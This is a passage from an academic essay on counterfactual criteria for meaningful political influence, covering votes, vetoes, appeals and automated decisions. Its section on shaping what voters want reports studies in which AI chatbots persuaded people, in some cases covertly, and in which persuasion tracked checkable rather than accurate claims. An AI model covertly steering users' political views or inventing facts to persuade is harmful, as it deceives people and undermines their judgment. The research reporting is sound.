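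Brennan and Sayre-McCord accept that a group of voters, and not just a decisive voter, can be responsible for a result, but they deny that this kind of credit is a good guide to action. In their example, seven coast guards receive two distress calls, one from a ship with 140 people aboard and one from a boat with one person. The large rescue vessel needs a crew of six, and the small one needs a crew of one. If all seven join the large vessel, each can claim a part in saving 140 people, but the person in the boat drowns. One of them should take the small vessel, and to see this they must ask what difference each would make. A philosophy blog post, *Valuing Unnecessary Causal Contributions* (2015), similarly grants Goldman's notion of causal contribution but questions why it should matter morally.

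This objection concerns what a voter should do, so it does not show that voters in a landslide had no influence. But it suggests that causal credit for an outcome differs from the ability to change it, and the counterfactual-influence criterion is about the second. Nick's own conclusions support this distinction. She argues that non-voters are also causally responsible for the result if there were enough of them to have changed it. Most elections have that many non-voters, so only those who voted for the losing side would bear no responsibility. That may be a sensible way to assign blame for a bad government, but it would be a strange test of whose participation was meaningful.

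Voters can even get credit for an outcome that no change in their votes would have altered. Suppose a country elects a right-wing party, but a foreign power would have installed the same party in a coup if the Communists had won. Lovett and Zuehl discuss this case in a footnote to *The Possibility of Democratic Autonomy*. Because the coup never happened, the votes put the party in power, and they count as causes under Wright's test.

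On Chockler and Halpern's approach, whether the votes count as causes depends on which hypothetical situations one allows. They count if one may suppose that the Communists win and the foreign power does nothing, but not if the foreign power's intentions make that supposition unreasonable. Chockler and Halpern discuss a version of their definition that excludes unreasonable suppositions. An enforcer could use the same restriction to rule out changes of vote that would never happen, but the result would depend heavily on what the enforcer considered realistic.

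### Influence that people have together

The group-level test gives the right result in the coup case, since the voters as a body could not have changed who governed. But passing it shows only that a group the citizen belongs to has influence, and it is not obvious why she should care about that.

Lovett and Zuehl think self-government is valuable as a form of autonomy, which they understand as being the author of one's own life. The usual objection, made by Kolodny among others, is that people are autonomous when important matters are up to them, whereas in a democracy each citizen only has a say in what everyone decides. One version is that a single vote almost never changes an election, so no voter is a cause of the result. Lovett and Zuehl reply, following Goldman, that votes can contribute to a result without being necessary for it. The other version is that authorship requires control,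 which no individual citizen has. They concede that no citizen is the sole author of a law, but argue that many citizens can be its joint authors, as the members of a jazz quartet are joint authors of a performance that none of them controls.

Joint authorship requires a joint intention. Each member must aim for the group to do something together and have a plan for her own part, and the members' plans must fit together. Most members must also be disposed to do their parts only if they expect enough of the others to do theirs. Lovett and Zuehl imagine that many Democratic voters in 1932 intended, together with their fellow Democrats, to create a system of social security, and elected Franklin Roosevelt for that reason. If that intention led to the Social Security Act three years later, those voters were joint authors of the Act.

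Lovett and Zuehl argue that a citizen's share of authorship does not shrink in proportion to her individual influence, so it can be worth something even when she has one vote among 300 million. Authorship depends instead on how much the joint intention influenced the policy, and an intention may be powerful because millions of people share it. This explains how self-government could be valuable in a large country, but it assumes that voters have such intentions, and people often vote for the same party for incompatible reasons. The group-level test does not need this assumption, because it depends only on what would have happened if the group had voted differently.

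Lovett and Zuehl still hold that a joint author must have some causal influence on the outcome, however small, because a joint intention is made up of individual ones. They say that when a brick breaks a window, the momentum of each of its atoms contributes to the break. Abizadeh and Vetta report a dispute about what causes an overdetermined outcome, in which David Lewis holds that only the collective does and Jonathan Schaffer holds that the individuals do. The brick example probably won't settle this dispute, because the window would have broken without any particular atom, so someone who denies that individual voters are causes can say the same about atoms.

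The dispute matters when officials wrong only one person. Suppose they secretly throw away one woman's ballot at every election, and no election is ever close enough for it to change the result. The electorate keeps almost all of its influence. It is hard to say what influence she has lost if only the collective causes the results, but if individuals contribute, she has lost all of hers, and her voting power would be zero under the Recursive Measure. An enforcer therefore needs some individual test alongside the group-level one, even if it only checks that each vote is counted.

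In *We the People*, Collins and Lawford-Smith also distinguish the two levels. They ask whether a democratic state's actions, such as waging a war or signing a treaty, are the actions of its whole polity, including its voters. They require, among other things, that the polity as a group controls what the state does and that each voter has some influence over it. They disagree with each other about whether states usually meet these conditions, but agree that the answer depends partly on how much discretion officials have. Voters who can replace a government may have no control over the treaties it signs, so a polity can pass the group-level test for one outcome and fail it for another.

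### Groups that cannot act and groups that never win

The group-level test is too easy to pass if it allows any imaginable change of behavior. The laborers who built the pyramids could have stopped the work by all refusing to continue. In that sense, almost any population has influence over its rulers. Lovett and Zuehl deny that the laborers were joint authors of the pyramids, because anyone who tried to organize a refusal would have been executed. A group has an option only if its members can coordinate on it. Soldiers may share their generals' goals, but they also cannot coordinate on choosing a different country to invade. Elections make coordination much easier, because people who want a change of government can each vote for it without first organizing a revolt. An enforcer would still have to check that people are free to campaign and learn what others intend.

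A group can have influence that some of its members never share, as with the hand-picked board members whom three allies always outvote. The same can happen to a large minority. In a town of 1,000 voters where 600 always vote one way and 400 the other, the electorate passes the group-level test, but the 400 lose every time.

Lovett and Zuehl accept that such a permanent minority enjoys relatively little self-government. They think ordinary losers are better off, because people who lose today may have helped make older laws that are still in force. This reason does not apply to people who have never won. Losers may also agree with the general policy and disagree only about details, such as whether Britain's National Health Service should receive £190 billion or £200 billion. Joint authorship does not require equal power, and Lovett and Zuehl say it is compatible with John Stuart Mill's proposal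 to give educated people extra votes.

Abizadeh argues that permanent minorities have less power than majorities, even when every vote has the same weight. In *Counter-Majoritarian Democracy* (2021), he says the usual defense of majority rule leaves out the power of numbers and so cannot explain this inequality. The Recursive Measure reflects it, because if the 400 always oppose the 600, they score zero in every vote.

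However, the measure is less reliable when a powerless minority sometimes agrees with the majority. On the five-member board with three allies, suppose that each of the two outsiders agrees with the allies half the time, independently. An outsider never changes a decision, but she scores 3/5 when the vote is 5–0 and 3/4 when she joins the allies and the other outsider doesn't, for an average of about 0.34, compared with 0.78 for each ally. The measure gives the outsiders less power than the allies, but still substantial credit for adding votes that nobody needed. If the three allies are treated as a single party with three votes, the outsiders' power drops to zero.

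Applying the group-level test to the minority separately avoids this problem, but only if the test covers many decisions. The losing side in any election lacked the votes to win, so a single loss does not show that a group is powerless. The test must also consider whether the majority ever divides. In the town of 1,000, if at least 101 of the 600 sometimes break away, the 400 can win by voting with them. If that never happens, all 400 could stay at home for years without changing any decision.

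## Influence in the wrong direction, and influence over the voters themselves

The individual and group-level tests both count any change in the outcome as influence, whichever way the outcome moves. Suppose the mayor of the town with one clinic always does the opposite of what her five-member council decides. If the council votes 3–2 to keep the clinic, she closes it, and if one member of the majority had switched, she would have kept it open. Each member is decisive as often as under an obedient mayor, with a probability of 0.375 if the others vote by coin toss, so the council passes both tests. Pettit made the general point in 2008 that a government that always frustrated what its people supported would be under their influence, because their attitudes would affect what it did, but not under their control.

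The council could get what it wants from this mayor by voting for the opposite. This fails if she responds to what the members want rather than how they vote, or if they can't tell when she will reverse them. Suppose she secretly tosses a coin before each vote to decide whether to obey the council or do the opposite. A member's vote still changes the outcome with probability 0.375, but half of those changes go against what the member wants. An enforcer could account for this by taking the chance that a vote moves the outcome toward what the voter wants and subtracting the chance that it moves the outcome away. The result is 0.375 under the obedient mayor, −0.375 under the contrary one and zero under the one who tosses a coin.

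Pettit gives the example of a man who stands in the middle of an intersection waving his hands. He influences the traffic, but a police officer who does the same thing controls it, because the officer's influence gives the traffic a pattern.

### A direction that everyone can accept

When citizens disagree, the right direction is much harder to identify. In his later work, Pettit requires a direction that every citizen is actually disposed to accept, leaving aside those who refuse to live on equal terms with others. The political scientist Sean Ingham doubts that any such direction exists. In *Theorems and Models in Political Theory* (2015), he asks why a hedge fund manager and an assembly-line worker should be expected to accept the same one, however willing they are to treat each other as equals.

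Ingham argues that Pettit's model of a working democracy relies on a weaker requirement. In the model, people must defend their proposals with considerations that everyone regards as relevant. This gradually produces shared norms, and the government may choose only policies that comply with them. But a policy can comply with every shared norm and still be unacceptable to every citizen, if each objects on grounds that someone else rejects.

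The weaker requirement also allows the government to respond perversely. Ingham's example has two citizens and three policies. X redistributes income, Y rewards merit without redistribution, and Z is efficient but leaves opportunities unequal. One of the norms is John Rawls's difference principle, which permits inequalities only if they benefit the worst-off.

| Norm | Policies it permits | First citizen accepts it | Second citizen accepts it at first | Second citizen accepts it later |
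|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | X, Y, Z | yes | yes | yes |
| Fair equality of opportunity | X, Y | yes | yes | no |
| Meritocracy | Y | no | yes | no |
| Difference principle | X | no | no | yes |

At first the citizens share the norms of efficiency and fair equality of opportunity, so the government must choose X or Y. It likes Z best and Y least, so it chooses X, which the second citizen finds unacceptable because it violates meritocracy. She then replaces fair equality of opportunity and meritocracy with the difference principle, and X becomes the only policy she accepts. But the two citizens now share only the norm of efficiency, which leaves the government free to choose Z. By coming to accept X, she has caused the government to replace it with Z, which she rejected before and still rejects.

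Ingham considers a rule, which he calls positive responsiveness, that forbids such reversals. A citizen has a reason to prefer X to Z if she accepts a norm that permits X and forbids Z. Under the rule, policy may move from X to Z only if some citizen has gained a reason to prefer Z or lost her reasons to prefer X. Neither has happened here, so the government would have to stay with X, which it could do without violating any shared norm.

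If there are at least three options, however, Ingham proves that a government that always complies with shared norms will respond perversely to some possible change of opinion unless there is a dictator. A dictator here is a citizen whose norms the government never violates, whatever everyone else thinks. The proof uses the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, which implies that if at least three options can win, any voting rule without a dictator sometimes rewards people for misreporting their preferences. Ingham turns each voter's ranking into a list of norms, the first permitting only her top choice, the next her top two, and so on. If the government never responded perversely, nobody could gain by misreporting a ranking, and by the theorem that is possible only with a dictator.

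The theorem assumes that for every combination of norms citizens might hold, the government has one policy it would adopt, as long as each citizen's norms permit at least one option. The choice of policy can depend only on which norms people accept. Ingham suggests that considering how strongly people hold their preferences might offer a way out. He also thinks that if the theorem shows any of the requirements to be unreasonable, it is positive responsiveness, not equality or compliance with shared norms.

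The theorem doesn't establish how often perverse responses would happen. With only two options, simple majority voting avoids them. With three or more, every government of Pettit's kind without a dictator could conceivably respond perversely, so an enforcer who failed governments for that possibility would fail them all. It would make more sense to ask whether perverse responses are common and whether voters can predict them.

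### When more votes cost a party seats

German constitutional law takes much the same approach. In July 2008 the Federal Constitutional Court, in *Provisions of the Federal Electoral Act*, struck down part of the method for allocating seats in the national parliament, the Bundestag. Under that method, a party could lose seats by winning more votes.

Each German voter has two votes, one for a district candidate and one for a party's list. The list votes determined how many seats a party was entitled to nationally, and those seats went to its state lists in proportion to the votes each list received. A party that won more districts in a state than its share of seats there kept the extra seats, called overhang seats.

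Suppose a party is entitled to 60 seats nationally, of which 10 belong to state A, 20 to state B and 30 to the rest of the country. It has won 13 districts in A, so it has three overhang seats and 63 seats in all. Now suppose it gets more list votes in A, enough to move one of its 60 seats there from B, but too few to earn a sixty-first. It is now entitled to 11 seats in A, but it already has 13, so it gains nothing there. In B it falls from 20 seats to 19, so the extra votes reduce its total from 63 to 62.

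The court found that this was not a rare accident and usually affected the result when there were overhang seats. The Bundestag elected in 2005 had 16 overhang seats. If the Social Democrats had received about 19,500 fewer list votes in Hamburg, they could have gained one more seat.

In 2005 one district in Dresden voted two weeks after the rest of Germany because a candidate had died, so its voters could work out in advance what effect their votes would have. Angela Merkel's Christian Democrats urged supporters there to leave the list vote blank, according to DW's *Top Court Orders Change to German Election Law by 2011* (2008). Because list votes for the party could predictably hurt it, these supporters could help it by withholding them. Most German voters could not predict the effect of their votes in this way. Germany's top court held that the method of allocating seats violated the directness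 of elections, because voters could not tell whether they were helping their party's candidates or defeating them.

The court also held that the method violated the equality of elections, since each vote must be able to help the party it is cast for. Equality permits a vote to have no effect, as when someone votes for a losing candidate under majority rule, but it does not permit a vote to carry both a chance of helping and a chance of harming the voter's own cause. The court objected to systems that produce this effect by design or "in typical constellations", a more practical standard than a ban on every conceivable reversal.

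The court left the sitting Bundestag in place and gave the legislature until June 30, 2011 to fix the law. The legislature missed the deadline and passed a new law later that year. Under this law, each state's number of seats depended on turnout. An extra voter could therefore win her state a seat that went to another party, while her own party lost one elsewhere. In July 2012 the court struck down this law too, partly for that reason, and the legislature changed the rules again in 2013.

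### Shaping what voters want

Votes that always move the outcome in the intended direction may still be worth little if someone else decides what the voters want. Suppose the mayor now obeys her council, but a consultant can talk any member into anything. The members vote sincerely, the majority gets what it wants, and in a 3–2 vote each member of the majority is decisive. Yet the consultant decides whether the clinic stays open. An enforcer who varied only the members' votes, or only their preferences when they voted, would miss the consultant's influence. To detect it, the enforcer would have to keep the consultant's aims fixed and ask whether the outcome would have differed if the members had started out with different views.

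No real persuader is as good as this consultant, but AI systems are now more persuasive than expert humans. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI system, without being told which, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic.

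Compared with the control group, ordinary people moved their partners' opinions by 4.7 points on average, professional canvassers by 6.9, and elite debaters, including four world champions, by 8.3. In the experiments with laypeople and debaters, AI moved opinion by about 14 points. The debaters had chosen the issues and prepared in advance, and they could win up to £1,000. Forty-three of them returned after two practice sessions against the AI that had beaten them, and moved opinion by 9.7 points. They matched the AI only when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as the debaters did. In the fourth experiment, participants could give a £1 bonus to charity, and AI raised donations by 21 pence on average, compared with 7 pence for canvassers.

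Most of the change in opinion wore off. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among participants who replied to a follow-up, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A similar follow-up on donations also found no detectable effect.

These participants had also agreed to a conversation, which lasted 14 minutes on average. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when people haven't agreed to a debate. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups for eight weeks. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. A second used an ordinary chatbot, and a third did the same and then had a single openly persuasive conversation. The covert arguments moved opinion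 by 0.034 standard deviations and the open conversation by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these effects are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla conclude that earlier experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force people into a debate. One Democratic firm's experience in the 2026 U.S. midterms fits this. The firm told CBS News that its more than 3 million text messages had led to about 35,000 conversations between voters and its AI agents, or roughly one for every 86 messages (*Campaign texts, now powered by AI*).

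A shift of a single point could still decide a close election. If 505,000 of a million voters support one side and 10,000 of them (1 percent of the electorate) switch, the other side wins with 505,000. But the covert chatbot argued against whatever each user already believed, so its effects would partly cancel out across a population. Someone trying to swing an election would push everyone the same way. Even then, nobody knows whether a small shift on one economic policy would carry over to votes. On this evidence, covert persuasion might settle some close contests, but most outcomes would still depend on what voters thought beforehand.

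### Where persuasion becomes manipulation

A criterion that protected voters from all influence over their opinions would rule out election campaigns, as well as the debaters, who changed people's minds by arguing with them. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, the communication scholar Felix Simon (2026) makes the usual distinction between persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, and manipulation, which bypasses that process through deception.

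Adam Lovett, who with Zuehl defended the idea of citizens as joint authors of their laws, argues in *Democratic Autonomy and the Shortcomings of Citizens* (2020) that influence also impairs autonomy when it exploits people's irrationality, as Iago exploits Othello's jealousy. By this standard, much ordinary politics is suspect. In one experiment he cites, U.S. state legislators wrote to constituents who disagreed with them about a policy. The letters changed opinions, but those with more arguments were no more effective. Lovett thinks people often adopt their party's position and then interpret the evidence to fit it.

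Lovett also doubts that giving people good reasons is always enough to respect their autonomy. He imagines a master rhetorician who could convince you of anything and chooses to persuade you, with sound arguments, to eat your greens. You reach the right conclusion for the right reasons, but you would have believed the opposite just as readily if the rhetorician had preferred it. Lovett suggests that influence respects autonomy only if it could not easily have failed to give you a correct attitude based on good reasons.

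By that standard, the AI systems in the British experiments look worrying. The number of checkable claims they made predicted their success better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also bad at spotting falsehoods. Their sense that a partner had made things up had almost no correlation with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. An AI system with a worse case could therefore invent facts and do about as well as one with a better case.

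A counterfactual criterion could include a test of whether a persuader could have produced the opposite opinion just as easily. If so, the opinion reflects the persuader's aims more than the voter's judgment. But when a question has good arguments on both sides, an honest advocate might also be able to persuade voters either way. To tell the advocate from a rhetorician, whoever enforces the criterion would have to judge how good the arguments were, and an enforcer with the power to discount badly founded opinions could end up ruling the voters.

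Rules about process avoid some of this danger. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested disclosure on 60 British policy issues on which AI had previously been persuasive. A simple label made little difference. But when participants saw before the conversation that the chatbot was meant to persuade them, along with its exact instructions, it persuaded them less on every issue. An enforcer could require such disclosure without judging anyone's opinions, though it would not know whether people had resisted bad arguments or become suspicious of good ones. According to CBS News, most U.S. states don't require campaigns to tell voters that they are texting with AI.

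One could also measure people's influence against the views they held before anyone tried to change them. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) uses this kind of benchmark for people who rely on an AI adviser. In its model, a person follows the adviser's messages some fraction of the time and otherwise acts as she would have anyway. Messages can increase that fraction, which fades with disuse. If the adviser can recommend anything the person could do, following it more often never increases what she can guarantee for herself regardless of its messages, and usually reduces it. The model would suit a voter who gradually stops checking an assistant's voting advice, because her goals stay the same and only her power to pursue them shrinks.

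But Oberman leaves changes in the goals themselves to future work. He also leaves out people who use what the adviser says to form a plan of their own, as people do when persuasion works as it should. If a voter's original views were always the benchmark, anyone who learned something from a campaign would count as having lost power.

Competition between persuaders offers some protection, since a voter who hears both sides is less vulnerable to either. However, Hackenburg and colleagues point out that rival campaigns may depend on the same few AI companies. Even if every campaign had equal access to the best systems, a company could give one side an advantage by deciding which positions its models will argue for.

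## Vetoes and appeals

People vote on a known day, and anyone can look at the count and ask what a different vote would have changed, but vetoes and rights of appeal may go unused for years. How often vetoes block something and how often appeals succeed are poor guides to whether these rights are meaningful, though an enforcer could easily collect both figures. People who expect a veto change their plans to avoid it, so the most effective vetoes may never be used. The appeals that reach a decision are also an unrepresentative sample of the decisions people might have challenged.

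### Vetoes that nobody has to use

Someone once asked Sir Eyre Crowe, a senior official in the British Foreign Office in the early twentieth century, how much public opinion influenced foreign policy. Crowe could name only one occasion, a dispute over Venezuela, when it had forced the office to change course. But officials discussed almost every day how the public and Parliament would react to possible moves, and they avoided those that would have forced them to back down.

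The political scientist Carl Friedrich called this the rule of anticipated reactions. Anticipating reactions can also make people look more powerful than they are. In *Decisions and Nondecisions*, Bachrach and Baratz (1963) imagine a president who sends Congress only the bills that most of its members will like. Congress passes all of them, but that doesn't show that he has power over Congress, since he may have been the one who gave way.

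Models of veto bargaining predict the outcome when one side makes proposals and the other can only accept or reject them. *Models of Vetoes and Veto Bargaining* (Cameron and McCarty 2004) sets out the basic version, in which policy is a point on a line and each side prefers whatever is closer to its own ideal. Suppose the line runs from 0 to 100, current policy is at 80, Congress wants 20 and the president wants 60. If the president had no veto, Congress would pass a bill at 20. With a veto, he will accept anything between 40 and 80, because current policy is 20 points from his ideal. The best Congress can do is a bill at 40, which he signs, so the veto has moved policy by 20 points even though he never used it.

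The U.S. Congress can override a veto with a two-thirds majority, so the outcome also depends on the member whose vote would complete that majority. If her ideal is 55, she prefers anything between 30 and 80 to current policy. Congress can then pass a bill at 30. The president prefers current policy, but in the model he signs any bill that would survive his veto.

| Current policy | President's veto | Bills that could become law | What Congress does |
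|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | None | Any | Passes a bill at 20 |
| 80 | Cannot be overridden | 40 to 80 | Passes a bill at 40 |
| 80 | Can be overridden, pivotal member at 55 | 30 to 80 | Passes a bill at 30 |
| 80 | Can be overridden, pivotal member at 45 | 10 to 80 | Passes a bill at 20 |
| 50 | Cannot be overridden | 50 to 70 | Passes nothing |

The president vetoes nothing in these cases, although with current policy at 80 his veto may be worth 20 points, 10 points or nothing. In the last row Congress doesn't propose a bill, because it prefers current policy to every bill he would sign. Cameron and McCarty conclude that it is impossible to infer the extent of veto power from how often presidents use it.

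Real presidents do veto bills, and the model can explain this if Congress is unsure what the president wants. Suppose there is no override, current policy is at 80 again, and the president's ideal might be either 60 or 70. A president at 70 is tougher and rejects anything below 60. Congress can pass a bill at 60 for certain, or it can try 40 and risk being left with 80. It does better on average by trying 40 if the chance of facing the tougher president is below one half. If Congress puts that chance at 30 percent, it sends a bill at 40, which the tougher president vetoes. If it puts the chance at 60 percent, it sends a bill at 60, which either president signs. So a president with a reputation for toughness may use his veto less often but benefit more from having it.

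Recent American practice is at least consistent with this. *Veto Threat Bargaining with a Bicameral Congress* reports that presidents routinely threatened vetoes over a thirty-year period in which actual vetoes dropped sharply. The threats may have made vetoes unnecessary. But presidents would also have little to veto if a divided Congress passed few bills, and we can't tell from the two trends alone which explanation is right.

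A more useful figure is how often measures become law over the holder's opposition, which political scientists call the roll rate. Cameron and McCarty predict it will be lower when the president has a veto. They suggest using it to test whether early American presidents felt bound to use the veto only to protect the Constitution, as some scholars think. If presidents did, Congress should have rolled them more often before that norm broke down than afterward.

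The roll rate also has a weakness, because a president who agrees with Congress will rarely be rolled whether or not he has a veto. A better test would be whether proposals move when the veto holder's wishes change. In the example with current policy at 80 and no override, replacing a president at 60 with one at 70 moves the bill from 40 to 60. An enforcer could look for such shifts after a change of officeholder, but it would have to learn the holder's views from something other than vetoes and make sure that whatever changed the officeholder did not also change the legislature.

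### Whether the veto would hold

A British bill becomes law only when the monarch agrees to it. According to UK Parliament, the last monarch to refuse was Queen Anne, who rejected the Scottish Militia Bill in 1708. The right to refuse still exists, but UK Parliament's glossary entry *Royal Assent* describes assent as a formality today. The bargaining model predicts the same absence of vetoes when a veto is perfectly effective, because drafters adjust their bills to avoid a refusal. But nobody drafting a British bill today has reason to move it toward the monarch's position.

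Part of the explanation, from Bachrach and Baratz, is that a sanction gives its holder power only if the person threatened believes the holder would impose it. In their example, a famous general who thinks the president lacks the will or the popular support to use his constitutional powers may defy him. Similarly, a veto that everybody expects to go unused has no effect on proposals, even if it is absolute in law.

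The counterfactual-influence criterion is mainly about what a veto holder could do, rather than beliefs about what she would do. *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025) defines this capacity precisely. It represents a decision process as a tree, with a branch for each possible next step. An agent could have prevented an outcome if, at some point on the path actually taken, she had a strategy that would have secured the other outcome whatever everyone else did. The paper uses this definition to decide who is responsible for a result, but the definition also works as a test of whether someone had a veto.

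Their main example is the launch of American nuclear missiles. The president must authorize it, and then two officers must turn their keys at the same moment. The keys are 12 feet apart, so no one can turn both. If the missiles launch, each of the three had a strategy that would have prevented it. If the president gives the order and one officer refuses, neither officer had a strategy that would have ensured a launch, because the other could always have refused. A veto lets its holder keep things as they are but not make anything happen.

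The definition is too strict to apply to everyone who takes part in a decision. On a three-member committee that votes by secret ballot, no member can secure either result alone. Naumov and Tao consider processes in which everyone can see what has happened so far. They prove that, whatever the outcome, someone could have secured the other one only if every path through the process includes a moment when one person could have settled the matter either way. They call such a process an elected dictatorship. Requiring that someone have this power behind every decision would therefore mean requiring a kind of dictator, so an enforcer still needs the group-level test for votes.

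Naumov and Tao also discuss people who don't know which of their options would work. Alice holds a long straw and a short one, and Bob draws. One of the straws gives him the outcome he wants, but he can't tell which, so it would be strange to say that he could have secured that outcome. Previous work therefore requires that the agent know her strategy. Vetoes often fail this condition because the people who hold them lack the information to use them. If residents have 30 days to block a building plan but the town never publishes its plans, they formally have a winning move but don't know when to make it.

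The tree must also include what happens after the veto. In December 2008 Grand Duke Henri of Luxembourg said that he would not approve a law legalizing euthanasia. Parliament amended the constitution so that laws no longer needed his approval, and the euthanasia law took effect the following year. A tree that ended with his refusal would wrongly show that he could stop the bill.

Pettit requires that influence be unconditioned. A veto that others tolerate only while it goes unused fails this requirement because it depends on their goodwill, even if it has been in the constitution for a century. Every veto depends on somebody. An American president's veto works because officials and courts don't treat a vetoed bill as law. The reasonable reading of the requirement is therefore that a veto must not depend on the people it is supposed to restrain. An enforcer could check this by asking who would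 act if the restrained party ignored a veto, and whether they could do so without that party's help.

A harder, intermediate case is a veto that its holder can use once in ten years without losing it, but not once a month. She would save it for the proposals she most opposes, and the other side would have to guess which those are. Such a veto is partly conditioned but still affects policy, and I know of no way to classify it without a judgment about degree.

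### What a reversal rate shows

Pettit argues that a reasonably legitimate state should provide ways for citizens to contest the laws it makes or proposes. An appeal is one way to contest a particular decision, but it gives a citizen less power than a veto does. The appellant cannot guarantee that the decision will be reversed, because someone else decides. At most she can make the result depend on how good her case is.

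The usual statistic for appeals is the reversal rate, the share that change the original decision. A rate above zero shows that appeals sometimes make a difference, but it shows much less about how well they work. Suppose one benefits agency wrongly refuses 1,000 claims a year, 200 people appeal, and a tribunal that nearly always sides with the agency reverses 20 decisions. Another agency faces a tribunal that corrects every error it sees, so the agency checks its work and wrongly refuses only 100 claims. If 200 people appeal and 20 of them have good cases, this tribunal also reverses 20 decisions. The reversal rate is 10 percent in both places, but in the second the right of appeal has also prevented hundreds of wrongful refusals, so those claimants never had to appeal. This is another example of the rule of anticipated reactions.

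High success rates are just as ambiguous. In 2022, according to the health-policy organization KFF, private insurers in the Medicare Advantage program for older Americans denied 3.4 million requests to approve treatment in advance. Patients or their doctors appealed about a tenth of the denials, and more than 80 percent of those appeals succeeded at least in part. An appeal was clearly worth making, but appeals overturned only about 8 percent of all denials, and the figures don't show how many of the other patients would have won. Those patients may have had weaker cases, or been too ill or busy to appeal.

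George Priest and Benjamin Klein gave the economists' version of this problem in 1984, when they argued that the disputes that reach judgment are mostly the close ones. Their reasoning starts from the cost of going to court. Suppose a claim is worth $100,000 and a trial costs each side $10,000. If both sides think the plaintiff has a 95 percent chance of winning, she will accept anything above $85,000 and the defendant will pay anything up to $105,000, so they settle. They also settle, for a small sum or nothing, if both think the claim is hopeless. But if the plaintiff puts her chance at 65 percent and the defendant puts it at 40, she wants at least $55,000, he will pay at most $50,000, and they go to trial. With these costs, they go to trial only if her estimate is more than 20 percentage points higher than his.

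Disagreements that large are unlikely when the facts plainly favor one side. They arise near the line between winning and losing, where reading the evidence slightly differently changes the prediction. As the parties' estimates get more accurate, only cases very close to that line go to court, and plaintiffs win about half of them, wherever the line is. If a new law makes claims much easier to win, the cases that are obvious under the new law settle, different cases become the close ones, and plaintiffs still win about half of those. We can therefore learn almost nothing from the win rate in court about how the law treats people in general.

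The prediction of one half depends on strong assumptions, including that both sides have the same amount at stake. A government department that fears setting a precedent has more to lose than the individual opposing it. It will settle the cases it might lose and fight the ones it expects to win, so its win rate in court will be high. Steven Shavell showed in 1996 that any win rate is possible if one side knows more than the other. Daniel Klerman and Yoon-Ho Alex Lee argued in 2014 that selection is usually only partial, so changes in the win rate can still give some information about changes in the law. The insurers' 80 percent rate is far from one half, although it comes from internal appeals, not trials.

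An enforcer should look at the cases that never reach judgment. If an agency gives way as soon as someone files an appeal, the appeal changed the outcome and should count. The enforcer could also draw a random sample of unappealed decisions and have independent reviewers decide them again, to learn whether the people who didn't appeal had good cases. This is more expensive than reading a tribunal's annual report, but the sample isn't limited to people who had the money, patience or confidence to appeal.

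### Remedies that must be able to succeed

Human rights law has mostly avoided judging remedies by their success rates. Article 13 of the European Convention on Human Rights gives anyone with an arguable complaint that the state has violated their Convention rights a right to an effective remedy before a national authority. The European Court of Human Rights held in *Kudła v. Poland* (2000) that a remedy can be effective without any certainty that the applicant will win, but it must be capable of preventing the violation or providing redress, in practice as well as in law. The Polish government had argued that several procedures together gave people a remedy for unreasonably long court proceedings. The Court noted that the government had given no example of anyone obtaining relief that way.

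One success can be good evidence that a remedy works, but a long run of failures proves little if the complaints were bad. A remedy can fail even when judges hear the case carefully, as *Smith and Grady v. United Kingdom* (1999) shows. The armed forces had dismissed the applicants for being gay, and the British courts could strike down that policy only if it was irrational. The European Court of Human Rights found this threshold so high that the domestic courts could not properly consider whether the policy was justified. No argument about justification, however good, could have changed the result, and the Court found a violation of Article 13, the right to an effective remedy.

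This approach fits the counterfactual-influence criterion well. It varies the strength of the appellant's case and treats the remedy as real if a strong enough case would win. Leaving out cost and delay is somewhat risky, because a tribunal that would correct any error, but only after five years, is little use to someone who needs the money this month.

An appellant must also know what to argue, which is particularly difficult when the decision was automated. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) defines contestability as giving people enough information to demand that a decision be revoked. It examines a popular kind of explanation that describes a change that would have altered the result, for example that a bank would have approved a loan if the applicant's income had been $5,000 higher. This helps applicants who want to do better next time,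 but it is much less useful to those rejected because of an error in the data or the computation, since the explanation may never mention the error.

Huang and Grote propose letting people query the system a limited number of times with changes they choose. An applicant who disputes a record of a missed payment could then ask what would have happened without it. She would in effect be running the counterfactual test on her own case, though she would still need someone with the power to act on what she found.

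### Human review of automated decisions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if the effects are legal or similarly significant. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorizes. An organization that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision.

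An organization could try to get around the word "solely" by employing someone to click "approve" and claiming that a human had decided. Guidelines that European data-protection regulators adopted in 2018 rule this out. They require oversight to be more than a token gesture, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, make the same demand of AI systems in general. If a doctor disputes an AI diagnosis, for example, the system must let her change it and then act on her version.

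The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA supplied a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated a probability and that the lender had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the law would have had a gap, since the lender usually can't explain the score and the bureau would have had no duty to. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always leads to refusal. The Court of Justice was thus willing to consider what the outcome depends on as well as who formally decides.

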